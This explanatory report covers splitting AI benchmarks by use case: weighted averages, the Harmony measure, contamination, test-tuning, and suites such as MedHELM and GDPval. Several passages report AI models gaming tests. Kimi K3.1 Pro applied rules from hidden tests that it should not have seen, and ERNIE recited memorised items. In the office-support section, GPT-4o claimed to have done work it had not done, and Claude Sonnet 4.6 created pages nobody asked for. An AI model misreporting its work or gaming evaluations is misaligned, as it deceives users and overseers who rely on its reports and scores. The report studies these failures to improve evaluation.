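# Splitting AI benchmarks by use case to find where generalisation fails

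## What does it mean to split a benchmark by use case?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring a model's answers. An item might be a maths problem with a known solution or a faulty program that the model has to repair. The overall score is the average result over all the items. Developers usually publish this score when they release a new large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants.

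A use case is a kind of work that people use a model for, and it depends on the task, the users and the setting. Explaining a lease to a tenant and checking the same lease for a law firm are two use cases, because the reader and the stakes differ even though the document is the same. Splitting a benchmark by use case means grouping its items by the work they represent and scoring each group separately. This is useful because a model can do well on average and still fail at one use case.

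A partition divides a benchmark into groups so that every item belongs to exactly one group. A slice is any group of items that share a property, such as being longer than a page or containing German. Slices may overlap, since a long item can also contain German. Choosing the groups is a separate problem, and suites such as Stanford's HELM start from an explicit list of tasks and settings.

### The overall score as a weighted average

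For any partition, the overall score and the group scores obey a simple identity:

overall score = sum over the groups of (share of items × score)

Multiplying a group's score by its number of items gives the number of correct answers in that group. Adding these up and dividing by the total number of items gives the overall score. This doesn't work when groups overlap, because an item in two groups is counted twice.

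Suppose a developer tests an assistant on 1,000 items: 500 coding tasks, 250 texts to summarise, 150 tax questions and 100 passages to translate. The assistant scores 80% on each group. The developer then trains a new version and runs the same test.

| Use case | Items | Share | Old model | New model | Change | Effect on overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 500 | 50% | 80 | 90 | +10 | +5.0 |
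| Summarising | 250 | 25% | 80 | 84 | +4 | +1.0 |
| Tax questions | 150 | 15% | 80 | 78 | −2 | −0.3 |
| Translation | 100 | 10% | 80 | 50 | −30 | −3.0 |
| All items | 1,000 | 100% | 80 | 82.7 | +2.7 | +2.7 |

The overall score rises from 80 to 82.7, so a developer who looks at nothing else will release the new model as an improvement, even though translation has lost 30 points. As the last column shows, each group's change counts in proportion to its share of the items, so a ten-point gain on half the benchmark outweighs a 30-point loss on a tenth of it.

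Whoever assembled the benchmark chose the shares, which may differ from those in the requests people make of the assistant. Suppose that at one company 20% of requests concern coding, 30% summarising, 10% tax and 40% translation. With those weights the new model scores 71.0, while the old one still scores 80 because it does equally well at every use case. The new model's 2.7-point lead has become a nine-point deficit, although neither model's answers have changed. Even with equal weights for the four use cases, the new model is behind, at 75.5. If the other three keep their relative proportions, the two models break even when translation makes up about 17% of requests, and the company is better off with the old model above that share.

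*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) illustrates the same effect with a bridge whose spans alternate between two metres, which is safe, and eight metres, which is not. The average span is five metres, but a person walking across covers 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 metres. In Gans's model the spans are gaps in an AI system's knowledge, and users meet the wide gaps more often than a count of gaps would suggest. The model is theoretical and assumes that users' tasks fall evenly across the whole range. Users who learn where the wide gaps are can avoid them, and Gans also calculates the value of that knowledge.

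Weights can also come from people's preferences. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) starts from a ranking of models by preference and looks for weights on existing benchmarks that reproduce the ranking and also hold for new models. This proved feasible in experiments with 4,576 models, six benchmarks and seven reward models (programs that predict which answers people will like). Such weights help a buyer choose between models, but they are less useful for finding the job a model fails at, because the result is still a single number per model. Whatever the weights, that number doesn't show that a model scores only 50% on translation.

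### Three kinds of generalisation

The fall in translation is a regression, meaning a drop in score on some group of items from one model version to the next. A generalisation failure occurs when a model performs well on the cases it was trained or tuned on but not on other cases it is meant to handle. The fall is also a generalisation failure if the developer tuned the assistant on coding tasks and expected it to keep translating, but not if the developer dropped translation on purpose or the program that marks the translations broke.

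Researchers long tested generalisation by shuffling their data, training on one part and testing on the rest. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) report in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* that scores on GLUE, a popular suite of language tests, rose from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to above 90 within a year. Yet many studies found that models with excellent scores on shuffled data failed when the topic, style or phrasing changed. Hupkes and colleagues reviewed 449 papers and distinguish six types of generalisation, but three broader types are enough for a split by use case.

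One form of generalisation is to new items of the same kind. A model that scores 90% on 500 coding tasks should score about 90% on another 500 from the same source. In its 2026 *New Report*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls performance on the questions in the benchmark "benchmark accuracy" and performance across the wider universe of similar questions "generalized accuracy". Estimates of generalized accuracy are less certain because they also carry sampling error, which arises from the chance selection of questions for the test. In NIST's comparison of 22 models, some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

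A benchmark can be split by how each problem is presented, while the problem and its answer stay the same. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) used one language model to reword 500 problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic, and another to check that each rewording kept the original answer. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 93.4% on the original wording, but 38.2% when a problem counted as solved only if the model got the original and every rewording right. In one case, Phi-4 correctly added up the thickness of four books, but replied that it had too little information when a rewording also asked for the intermediate steps.

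Across the study's three benchmarks, each problem had about 20 rewordings on average. A model that got each of 20 rewordings right 95% of the time, independently, would get all 20 right only 36% of the time, so the 38.2% figure does not mean that a typical rewording halves Phi-4's accuracy. The experiment does establish that a correct answer to one wording is weak evidence that the model will answer the next one correctly. Thakur and colleagues did not measure whether human readers agree with the automatic checks.

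*A use case the model was not tuned on* is the kind that matters most for the translation example. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) give a real counterpart. They trained small language models by trial and reward in five simulated environments, including a web shop, a household and a grid world called BabyAI, and then tested each model in all five. Skill carried over easily within one environment. Training a seven-billion-parameter model on the easy shopping tasks raised its score on the hard ones by 60 points. Results between environments were mixed. When the same starting model was trained only on BabyAI, its average score over the five environments rose by 1.77 points, but its web shop score fell from 28.59 to 10.25.

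Most runs did not show a loss like that. In eight of the ten training runs that Xi and colleagues report, the average rose across the environments the model had not trained in. But the five-environment average rose in all ten, so a reader could not use it alone to tell those eight runs from the other two.

How well training generalises also depends heavily on which use case is tested. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), reinforcement learning in any one of four domains raised a small model's score on a maths benchmark by about 20 points. Its logic and puzzle scores hardly moved unless the training data came from those same domains. A developer who had checked only maths would have concluded that training in one domain readily improves performance in others.

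The line between a new item and a new use case is not sharp, either. *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalization in Behavioral Learning* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2023) partitioned test suites into narrow behaviours (such as recognising that negating a positive statement makes it negative), grouped these into broader classes such as negation, and trained models with some behaviours or classes left out. On sentiment analysis, which is judging whether a text is favourable, a score combining the behavioural tests with ordinary test data averaged 86.0 when training left out single behaviours and 78.2 when it left out whole classes. On reading comprehension the drop was smaller, from 49.2 to 46.7. The models were older and much smaller than today's assistants, but the results still show that how well a model seems to generalise depends partly on how broad the groups are. If all translation is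 one group, a model tuned on French has already seen the use case when it is tested on Finnish, but if each language has its own group, Finnish counts as a new use case.

How far results in one use case hold for another is one of the field's open questions, according to *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post from NIST's centre for AI standards by Keller, Steed and Bergman.

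### Where the practice came from

Scoring groups separately predates general-purpose assistants and comes partly from software testing. *The ML Test Score*, by Breck, Cai and colleagues at Google (2017), lists 28 tests and monitoring checks for machine-learning systems in commercial use, such as those that predict clicks on advertisements. One test checks whether quality is sufficient on all important slices of the data, such as users by country or films by genre. The paper gives the example of a model whose global accuracy improves by 1% while its accuracy for one country drops by 50%. The identity explains how this can happen, since a country with 2% of the users can lose 50 points while lowering the global figure by only one. Breck and colleagues suggest making the check part of the release process, with limits on each slice's error and on how much that error may change from the previous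 version. They add that a sudden drop often happens because a fault in data collection made part of the training data arrive late or go missing.

The practice also comes from the study of bias. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph, using portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Africa and Europe. IBM's program made errors on 12.1% of the portraits overall and on 34.7% of those of darker-skinned women. The overall error rate depends on the mix of people in the test set as well as on the program. In IJB-A, a US government set of face images, only 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women and 59.4% were lighter-skinned men. With that mix, IBM's error rates for the four groups (darker- and lighter-skinned women and men) would give an overall error rate of about 5%.

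Both of these older works dealt with systems that each did one narrow job. *Gender Shades* keeps the task the same and varies the person in the picture, whereas a split by use case varies the task, and one person may bring all four kinds of work in the assistant example in a single afternoon. The arithmetic is the same, but an unequal result means something different. If a program reads some people's faces worse than others', the gap is itself a reason for complaint, because those people are owed the same service. A gap between coding and translation doesn't by itself wrong anyone, and may only mean that the translation items are harder. It becomes a problem when a score is too low for the work or has fallen since the last version.

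Breck and colleagues also kept the two concerns apart, with one test for data slices and another for fairness between groups of users. But the same data can raise both concerns. "Users" in the definition of a use case refers to a role, such as a nurse or a tax adviser, and a model may serve nurses well on average while failing those who write to it in their second language. An evaluator has to divide the items by both use case and user group to find that failure.

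## What can a single benchmark's score hide?

A good score on one benchmark can mislead in three ways. One part of the benchmark may dominate the average, the developer may have tuned the model to the test, or the benchmark may contain no items from an important use case. Scoring each use case separately deals with the first problem but helps little with the second and not at all with the third.

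### Uneven composition

In the assistant example, half the items were coding tasks, and the gain in coding outweighed a collapse in translation. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) propose Harmony, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high when the groups in a benchmark are about the same size and the model does about equally well on each. They recommend publishing it next to the overall score.

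To calculate Harmony, Uzunoğlu and colleagues first group the items using the predictions of the model under test, rather than by topic. For each item, they record the probability the model assigns to every possible next word or piece of a word as it works through the correct answer, then average these probabilities over the length of the answer. Items with similar averages count as similar. A clustering program then sorts the items into between two and 20 groups, using whichever number gives the tightest and best separated clusters. To check the method, they mixed questions from four subjects so that one subject made up between 30% and 70% of the total. The estimated Harmony closely followed the true value.

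Groups made this way are not use cases, and two models may produce different groups from the same benchmark. But the rest of the calculation works for any partition, including one by use case.

The next step measures how close each group's score is to the overall score, using a bell-shaped curve called a Gaussian kernel:

closeness = exp(−((group score − overall score) / b)²)

A group that scores exactly the average has a closeness of 1, and the value drops towards 0 as its score moves away from the average in either direction. The bandwidth, b, sets how quickly closeness drops. It is the median distance of the group scores from their median, multiplied by 1.4826, a standard factor that makes the result comparable to a standard deviation. Uzunoğlu and colleagues set a minimum b of two percentage points.

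Each group then gets a performance mass, which is its share of the items times its closeness, rescaled so that the masses add up to 1:

mass = (share × closeness) / (sum over the groups of share × closeness)

Harmony is the normalised entropy of these masses:

Harmony = −(sum over the groups of mass × ln mass) / ln(number of groups)

Entropy measures how evenly a total is spread across groups. It is zero when one group has the whole total and highest when every group has the same amount. Dividing it by the logarithm of the number of groups makes the maximum 1.

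The old model in the assistant example scored 80 on all four use cases, so every closeness is 1 and the masses equal the shares. Its Harmony is 0.87, which is below 1 only because the four groups differ in size. For the new model, the median score is 81, the median distance from that score is 6 points, and b is about 8.9.

| Use case | Share | New model's score | Distance from 82.7 | Closeness | Mass |
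|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 50% | 90 | +7.3 | 0.510 | 0.416 |
| Summarising | 25% | 84 | +1.3 | 0.979 | 0.399 |
| Tax questions | 15% | 78 | −4.7 | 0.756 | 0.185 |
| Translation | 10% | 50 | −32.7 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The overall score rises from 80 to 82.7 while Harmony drops from 0.87 to 0.75, which is a reason to look at the groups.

They would still have to look at the group scores, because Harmony penalises a group far above the mean as much as one far below. A model that scores 50 on coding, 56 on summarising, 62 on tax and 90 on translation also has a Harmony of 0.75, although it does well only on translation. A model that scored 20 on everything would get 0.87, the same as the old model.

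Harmony can rise even as a failure gets worse. If the new model's translation score fell from 50 to 20, its Harmony would rise from 0.75 to 0.78. Translation's mass is already so close to zero that it can barely fall further, while the lower overall score is closer to the tax score and further from the coding score, which makes the other three masses more even. A low Harmony is therefore a useful sign of a failure, but a change in Harmony is a poor guide to how serious the failure is.

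The measure also treats equal shares as ideal, though they often are not. If a benchmark had the same mix as the company's requests in the earlier example (20% coding, 30% summarising, 10% tax and 40% translation), the old model's Harmony would be 0.92. The uneven mix would lower the Harmony, even though that mix makes the benchmark's overall score useful to the company.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues calculated Harmony for 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 models from five families, and compared the benchmarks by their average Harmony and how much it varied between models. ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, was one of the uneven benchmarks. Biology dominates it at the expense of geography, physics, chemistry and environmental science, so a model that is strong in biology can outscore one that is better across all the subjects.

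They also removed items that were too similar to one another. The lower a benchmark's Harmony, the more they removed, from 5% of the items up to half. The models' accuracy hardly changed on benchmarks with high Harmony, but on those with low Harmony it changed by statistically significant amounts, and Harmony rose. This fits the idea that repetitive items had distorted the original scores, but the design exaggerates the contrast, because removing half of a benchmark will usually change its score more than removing 5%, whatever its Harmony.

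Uzunoğlu and colleagues followed two small OLMo 2 models through training and found that Harmony, which measures how evenly a model performs across the groups, dipped early and then rose steadily. Overall accuracy barely improved, so a chart of it would not have shown that the models were becoming more even.

### Tuning to the test

Developers know which benchmarks people will look at, and they can train for them. They might write thousands of practice tasks that resemble the test, or teach the model the answer format that the scoring program expects. This is tuning to the test, and it can raise a score even if the model never sees a test item. Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in the training data, whether someone put them there or they came in with a large collection of web pages. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls tuning to the test "benchmaxxing" and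 contamination "benchleaking".

One way to look for either is to change the items a little. MaxxBench, by Gavin Lo and Justin Lo (2026), does this to 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark for coding agents, which are models that edit and run software on their own. Lo and Lo changed each task's requirements or starting code, and updated the reference solutions and automatic tests to match. A change can be as small as requiring lowercase filenames. An agent that can do the work should be able to adapt, but one that is only familiar with the original tasks may not.

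Many agents did much worse on the changed tasks. In November 2026, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison with two models:

| Tasks solved | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 75.8% | 83.8% |
| Changed tasks | 62.5% | 68.0% |
| Drop in points | 13.3 | 15.8 |

Both models lost between a sixth and a fifth of their successes. This is surprising because Datacurve, the company that made DeepSWE, had taken precautions to limit contamination. According to the research group Epoch AI, Datacurve wrote the benchmark's 113 tasks from scratch and did not add the solutions to the public projects they concern.

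However, the changed tasks may be harder, and the replication did not test for that. Testing a model whose training ended before DeepSWE came out would help show whether they are. Nobody could have tuned that model to DeepSWE's tasks, so if it also lost 15 points, difficulty would be the more likely explanation.

Terminal-Bench gives agents jobs to do on a computer's command line and marks the results with tests that the agents cannot see. Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker (2026) reported that in 23.3% of its attempts, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules found only in those hidden tests as if they were part of its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When the task file contradicted such a rule, Kimi K3.1 Pro still applied the rule.

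The replication found a smaller version of the same difference on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Kimi K3.1 Pro stated what appeared to be hidden rules while solving nine of 63 tasks, and Kimi K3 did so on one. When asked to list its instructions for a task about harmonising a tune in the style of Bach, Kimi K3.1 Pro gave the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks but the task does not mention. Any single case is weak evidence, because a model that knows music theory might guess those ranges and an automatic judge counted the cases. Guessing less easily explains why a model would stick to a rule that its instructions contradict.

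The paper's evidence on base models is stronger. A base model has learned to continue text but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. The researchers gave four base models a few solved examples followed by a test question, and let them keep writing after they had answered. Some of them then wrote out other questions from the same test with the correct answers, although neither those questions nor their answers were in the input.

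Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, along with the reference solutions. It copied a misspelling of "example" as "examble". It also reproduced 85.4% of OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and 80.1% of the arithmetic problems in GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval, none of OpenBookQA and 0.8% of GSM8K.

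To estimate how much the scores owe to these items, the researchers marked every reproduced item as wrong and called the result the Anti-Hack score. These are the averages over 20 benchmarks:

| Base model | Original average | Anti-Hack average | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 | 1.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 | 1.3 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 | 5.0 |
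| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 | 16.6 |

The adjustment moves ERNIE from first place to last. But it is harsh, because a model may be able to solve a problem it has also memorised. A gentler calculation from the published figures uses only the items ERNIE did not reproduce. These make up 14.6% of OpenBookQA, where ERNIE's Anti-Hack score is 14.2%, so it answered about 97% of them correctly. On GSM8K, the same calculation gives about 86%, compared with 92% for the items it did reproduce.

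By this estimate, contamination added about five points to ERNIE's GSM8K score of 91.2, whereas the Anti-Hack score implies that ERNIE would have scored 74 without contamination. The five-point estimate is probably too low, since a model may have seen items in training that it does not recite. The evidence that ERNIE trained on the test is very strong, but we can't tell from it how good the model is at arithmetic.

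Contamination makes use cases harder to compare because it doesn't affect them equally. ERNIE reproduced four fifths of GSM8K but nothing from MATH-500, which is also a maths benchmark. MiMo's losses were mostly in coding. If a developer tracks one benchmark for each use case, contamination in the coding benchmark will make coding look like a strength and may make the other uses look weak by comparison. The developer could then spend months trying to fix a weakness that doesn't exist and miss a real one in coding.

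Contamination led OpenAI to abandon SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that companies had long used to compare coding models. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that some of the tests check for things the problem descriptions leave out, and that models that had seen the problems in training were more likely to pass. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected this exposure, and advised other developers to stop reporting scores on it too.

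Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, deliberately cheated on a benchmark to find out how far tuning to a test can go. They used HELM-lite, a short version of Stanford's HELM suite whose ten parts include medical questions, law, translation and maths. In one experiment, they trained small models on the test items of nine parts and then tested them on all ten. One model, T5-small, averaged 87.9% on the parts it had trained on and 5.3% on the part left out.

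With OpenBookQA left out, a version of a model called BART scored zero on OpenBookQA but beat the best score on the public leaderboard of May 2025 on all nine other parts, though by only 0.2 points on medical questions. Its plain average over all ten parts was still 83.7, compared with 76.7 for the best listed scores on each part, whichever model achieved them.

These models have between 23 million and 220 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while a current assistant has many billions, and their designs date from 2019 and 2020. They could not have answered most of these questions without the cheating, so their failure on the tenth part is unsurprising. OpenBookQA offers four options per question, so random guessing would get about 25%, and a score of zero suggests that the model was not answering in the right form.

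The experiment therefore doesn't show how much contamination contributes to a large model's scores. It does prove that a model can get excellent results on nine kinds of task and have no ability at all on a tenth, and that an average over the ten may not reveal this.

The usual response is to keep the test items secret. In July, NIST (2026) launched a programme that does this, called AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). Organisations can submit an unpublished dataset with a task, and developers can volunteer their models for testing on it. NIST runs the tests and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. The programme page, NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, lists the first three tasks, which all involve analysing images, for quantum science, genomics and public safety. The programme started with results from a single model, and NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tests.

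Keeping a benchmark secret prevents the kind of copying that Hasan and colleagues carried out, but it also stops outsiders from looking for wrong answers or badly worded questions, so they have to trust whoever holds the data. Nor can they check whether the items resemble their own work. A law firm that wants to know how a model handles leases can pick out the lease questions from a public benchmark and score them separately, but with a secret one it gets scores only for the groups of questions that the organiser chose to report.

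A private test doesn't automatically stay secret. If the organiser sends questions to a model running on the developer's computers, the developer receives the questions. A developer who may submit many versions can also keep whichever scores best, which slowly tunes the model to the test even if nobody sees the questions. Hasan and colleagues suggest using private or regularly changing tests alongside public ones. That seems sensible, since everyone can inspect the questions in a public test, and a private one can show whether the public score is inflated.

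### Missing use cases

If the developer in the assistant example had never written any translation items, the benchmark would have 900 items, and the new model would score 86.3 on them against 80 for the old one. Its lead would grow from 2.7 points to 6.3. Harmony for the new model would also rise, from 0.75 to 0.81. Splitting the items into coding, summarising and tax would show only a two-point drop in tax, even though the new model would still be just as bad at translation.

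However a benchmark is divided, it cannot show how a system performs on use cases it does not contain, even if the benchmark is secret. NIST warns in its *FAQs* that results on its few initial tasks should not be expected to carry over to new data and tasks, though some generalisation may become possible in some circumstances once there are many more tasks.

A model that does well on everything in a benchmark may still do badly on what the benchmark leaves out. One reason is underspecification, which Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, mostly at Google, described in 2020. A training procedure is underspecified when it can produce many different models that do equally well on the usual test set, where the items come from the same source as the training data. These models may have learned different ways of solving the problem, and some of those ways stop working when conditions change.

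D'Amour and colleagues illustrated the idea with an epidemic. In the standard simple model, the early growth rate equals the rate at which each infected person infects others minus the rate at which infected people recover. If cases are growing at a rate of 0.2 a day, the infection and recovery rates could be 0.3 and 0.1, or they could equally be 0.5 and 0.3. With the first pair of values, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak, and with the second only about 9%. Both models would be equally accurate on a further week of early data, so testing them on it wouldn't show which peak to expect.

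The same thing happened when D'Amour and colleagues trained several copies of a system with the same data and method, changing only the random numbers that set its starting point. The copies scored almost the same on the usual test set. Their scores varied much more on stress tests, whose items are chosen to differ from the training data in a particular way. For image recognition, the stress tests included pixelated pictures. For a system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, they included photographs from a type of camera that was missing from the training data.

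These systems each had one narrow job, and the paper predates today's assistants, so the differences may not be the same size today, but the same logic applies. Two assistants could get identical scores in every group on coding, summarising and tax, yet be 30 points apart on translation. Those scores would give no sign of the gap, which could arise without either developer doing anything wrong.

Developers also have to detect underspecification differently from contamination. A developer who suspects contamination can change the existing items, as Lo and Lo did, and see whether the score holds. But changing coding tasks doesn't make them test translation. For that, the developer needs translation items, and has to learn from outside the benchmark that people want to use the assistant for translation.

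## How are the use cases chosen and the test items sorted into them?

An evaluator can list the use cases in advance, collect a sample of real work, test models inside one organisation's own application, or sort items by the features they activate inside a model. The same answers can point to different failures depending on how the evaluator groups the items.

Suppose an assistant answers 400 items, half on law and half on medicine. Some are short questions from the public, and the others are long documents that a professional wants checked.

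| Setting | Law | Medicine | Both subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from the public | 36 of 40 (90%) | 144 of 160 (90%) | 180 of 200 (90%) |
| Documents for professionals | 96 of 160 (60%) | 24 of 40 (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Both settings | 132 of 200 (66%) | 168 of 200 (84%) | 300 of 400 (75%) |

The assistant is weaker on long documents, but within each setting it does equally well on both subjects. Law has the lower total only because 160 of its 200 items are long documents. A developer who sorts only by subject will see a weakness in law and may train the assistant on more legal texts, which would probably do little good. The developer can see this only if each item is labelled by setting as well as subject.

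### A list written in advance

HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) is the best-known suite that starts from a list. Researchers at Stanford released it in 2022 and defined its scenarios by task, domain and language. Because a model can be accurate in a scenario but badly calibrated there, meaning that its confidence doesn't match how often it is right, HELM's coverage of both is useful. Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues note in *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) that it also covers robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency for the same scenarios.

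Writing the list of use cases first lets people see where test items are missing, because a use case with no items still appears on the list.

In *MedHELM*, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to medicine. They worked with a clinician to arrange 98 tasks from a published review into 21 subcategories within five categories. They then asked 29 clinicians from 14 specialties to match each subcategory to a category. The clinicians chose the intended category 96.7% of the time and rated the list's completeness at 4.21 out of 5. After reading the clinicians' 107 comments, the researchers expanded the list to 121 tasks in 22 subcategories. For example, the task of checking drug interactions belongs to the subcategory of planning treatments, within the category of clinical decision support.

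The researchers then found or built at least one benchmark for every subcategory. They used 17 existing benchmarks, adapted five from medical datasets and created 13, partly because hospital jobs such as scheduling had no benchmark.

They therefore sorted whole benchmarks rather than single items. The clinicians' agreement shows that the categories are clear, but it doesn't show that each benchmark represents its subcategory well. The EHRSQL benchmark, for example, was originally a test of code generation. It represents clinical research here because the model has to write database queries for researchers.

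These are the results for nine models available by May 2025, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Category | Benchmarks | Range of model scores |
|---|---|---|
| Patient communication and education | 8 | 0.76–0.89 |
| Clinical note generation | 6 | 0.74–0.85 |
| Medical research assistance | 6 | 0.65–0.75 |
| Clinical decision support | 10 | 0.61–0.76 |
| Administration and workflow | 5 | 0.53–0.63 |

Newer models may do much better, but the results show why the split is useful. Language models had already reached about 99% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and a hospital that looked only at that score would not have known that the models did worse on administrative work.

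The gap between categories may partly come from how answers are scored. Three language models rated notes and messages to patients, which are free text, from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity. Many other tasks, such as assigning billing codes, have a fixed answer. A fluent but flawed note can still get a 4, whereas a wrong code gets no credit. Comparing two models within a category is therefore safer than comparing one model's scores across categories.

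The overall average gives each of the 35 benchmarks equal weight, so a category's share depends on how many benchmarks it has rather than how much of a hospital's work it represents. Decision support makes up 29% of the average and administration 14%. Fifteen of the 22 subcategories have only one benchmark, so a low score in one of them may reflect a quirk of that dataset.

### A sample of real work

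Use cases can also be chosen from economic data. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. For each sector, it includes up to five occupations with the highest total pay, as long as the work is mostly digital. A language model classified every task listed for an occupation in O\*NET, a US government database, as digital or not. An occupation counted as mostly digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, after weighting them by relevance, importance and frequency.

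This gave 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, at least 30 per occupation. One task for an audio technician is to draw a stage plan for a touring band. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, five per occupation. Experts in the same occupation scored these by comparing a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which.

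Patwardhan and colleagues split the results for the 220 tasks in four ways:

- **By sector:** the strongest models came close to the professionals in government, retail and wholesale trade, while every model did poorly in some other sectors.
- **By occupation:** several models nearly matched the professionals in some occupations, and all of them did poorly in others.
- **By type of file:** Claude Opus 4.1 did best on every type except plain text, where GPT-5 led.
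- **By time needed:** models did best on tasks that take a professional under two hours, and steadily worse on longer ones.

Claude Opus 4.1 had the best overall result, matching or beating the professional on 47.6% of tasks. It also led in eight of the nine sectors, according to TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks*. A buyer who looked only at sectors might choose it for everything and miss GPT-5's lead on plain text. But that lead may partly reflect the occupations involved, because plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations than the other tasks, just as most of the legal items in the example above were documents.

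An occupation is also only part of a use case. GDPval's instructions contain all the context a model needs, which is rare in an office. When the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. GDPval also excludes work that requires talking to other people, using proprietary software or handling personal data. A high score for an occupation therefore applies only to its self-contained computer work.

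Newer models have since taken the same test. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, a leaderboard from a company that compares AI models, rates Claude Opus 5.5 highest at 1,866, followed by Muse Wonder Full at 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1,856. The margins of error are about 26 points, so the three are effectively tied. These are overall ratings relative to other models, so they don't show in which occupations models have improved since 2025, and the sectors where models were weak then may no longer be weak.

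Usage logs are another sample of real work. An analyst groups similar requests into use cases and weights each use case by its number of requests. But logs contain only the work that people already bring to a model. If an assistant translates badly, users will stop asking it to translate, and translation will end up with little weight. Patwardhan and colleagues call usage data a lagging indicator, and they designed GDPval to include work that few people use AI for yet.

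A list of occupations omits private uses such as planning a holiday. A developer could take the weights from the logs and use the list to look for work that is missing from the logs.

### One organisation's own application

A company that already knows what it wants a model for can test the model on that application. Grynets and colleagues, at the software company EPAM Systems, treat each application, together with its data, instructions and tools, as a use case. Their method has eight steps. The team defines the application and what to measure, connects it to the testing system, fixes a test plan and runs it. The team then checks the test for faults before attributing poor results to the model, compares only results obtained under the same conditions, chooses a model, and publishes its profile on a dashboard that the team monitors for changes. If nobody has tested a model on an application,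 its profile shows a blank for that application rather than a zero.

They tried this on three applications: an agent that converts database code, a chatbot that answers questions from documentation, and an agent that handles office support.

The first agent converted 216 pieces of code from Oracle's database system to PostgreSQL, and the researchers compared the results with what a real Oracle database did. The agent accepted 114 of its own conversions, but 25 of these were wrong or impossible to verify. The researchers counted 108 of the 216 as demonstrably correct on the inputs they tried. That number includes some that the agent had marked as failures, because they produced the same error as the original.

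Grynets and colleagues also scored an agent that does nothing, and its empty conversion beat the real agent's on every headline measure they had published until then. One measure compared each conversion's output with Oracle's and counted two empty outputs as a perfect match. They now reject any headline measure on which the do-nothing agent isn't clearly worse than a reference agent. This check takes little effort and is useful for any use case, because a group score means little if a model can get it without doing the work.

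The office-support test has 49 invented tasks of six types, such as creating a ticket or writing an email. Six models each tried every task once. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 1.2 changes per task, such as updating a ticket, second to Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 1.8. But splitting the results by task type shows that it sent no emails on the email-writing tasks. This may not be a failure of the model, because 15 of the 49 tasks need a contact address that none of the tools can provide. More changes are also not always better, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 created 13 wiki pages that nobody had asked for.

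The application also showed that GPT-4o claimed to have done the work on 14 of the 27 tasks where it changed nothing, while GPT-5.5 did so on only two of 28. A completion rate would not capture this difference.

Results like these may not carry over even to a similar application. In a related test, the researchers rewrote the descriptions that a model uses to sort incoming messages. Accuracy rose by 4.6 points with the weakest of three models, didn't change with the strongest, and fell by 3.4 points with the third. The researchers classed that fall as no result.

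### The model's internal features

People choose the groups in the methods above, but *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) uses concepts found inside a model as the groups.

A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers called activations. These are hard to interpret directly because one number can be involved in several ideas. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to turn the activations into a much longer list of features and rebuild the original activations from that list. Training penalizes it for using many features at once, so it learns to describe each token with only a few.

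Many of the features correspond to a recognisable concept, such as cooking times in recipes. To label a feature, another language model reads the passages that activate it most strongly and writes a short description.

Bohacek and colleagues used existing autoencoders for five small open models. Their main results are for Llama 3.1 8B, whose autoencoder has about 65,000 features. For every test item, they average each concept's activation over the item's tokens, so that long items don't count for more. They then calculate how much a benchmark covers the concept:

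coverage = (sum over items of the concept's activation) / (average of that sum over all concepts)

A coverage of 1 is average for that benchmark. The model's performance on the concept is its average score, with each item weighted by how strongly it activates the concept:

performance = (sum over items of score × activation) / (sum over items of activation)

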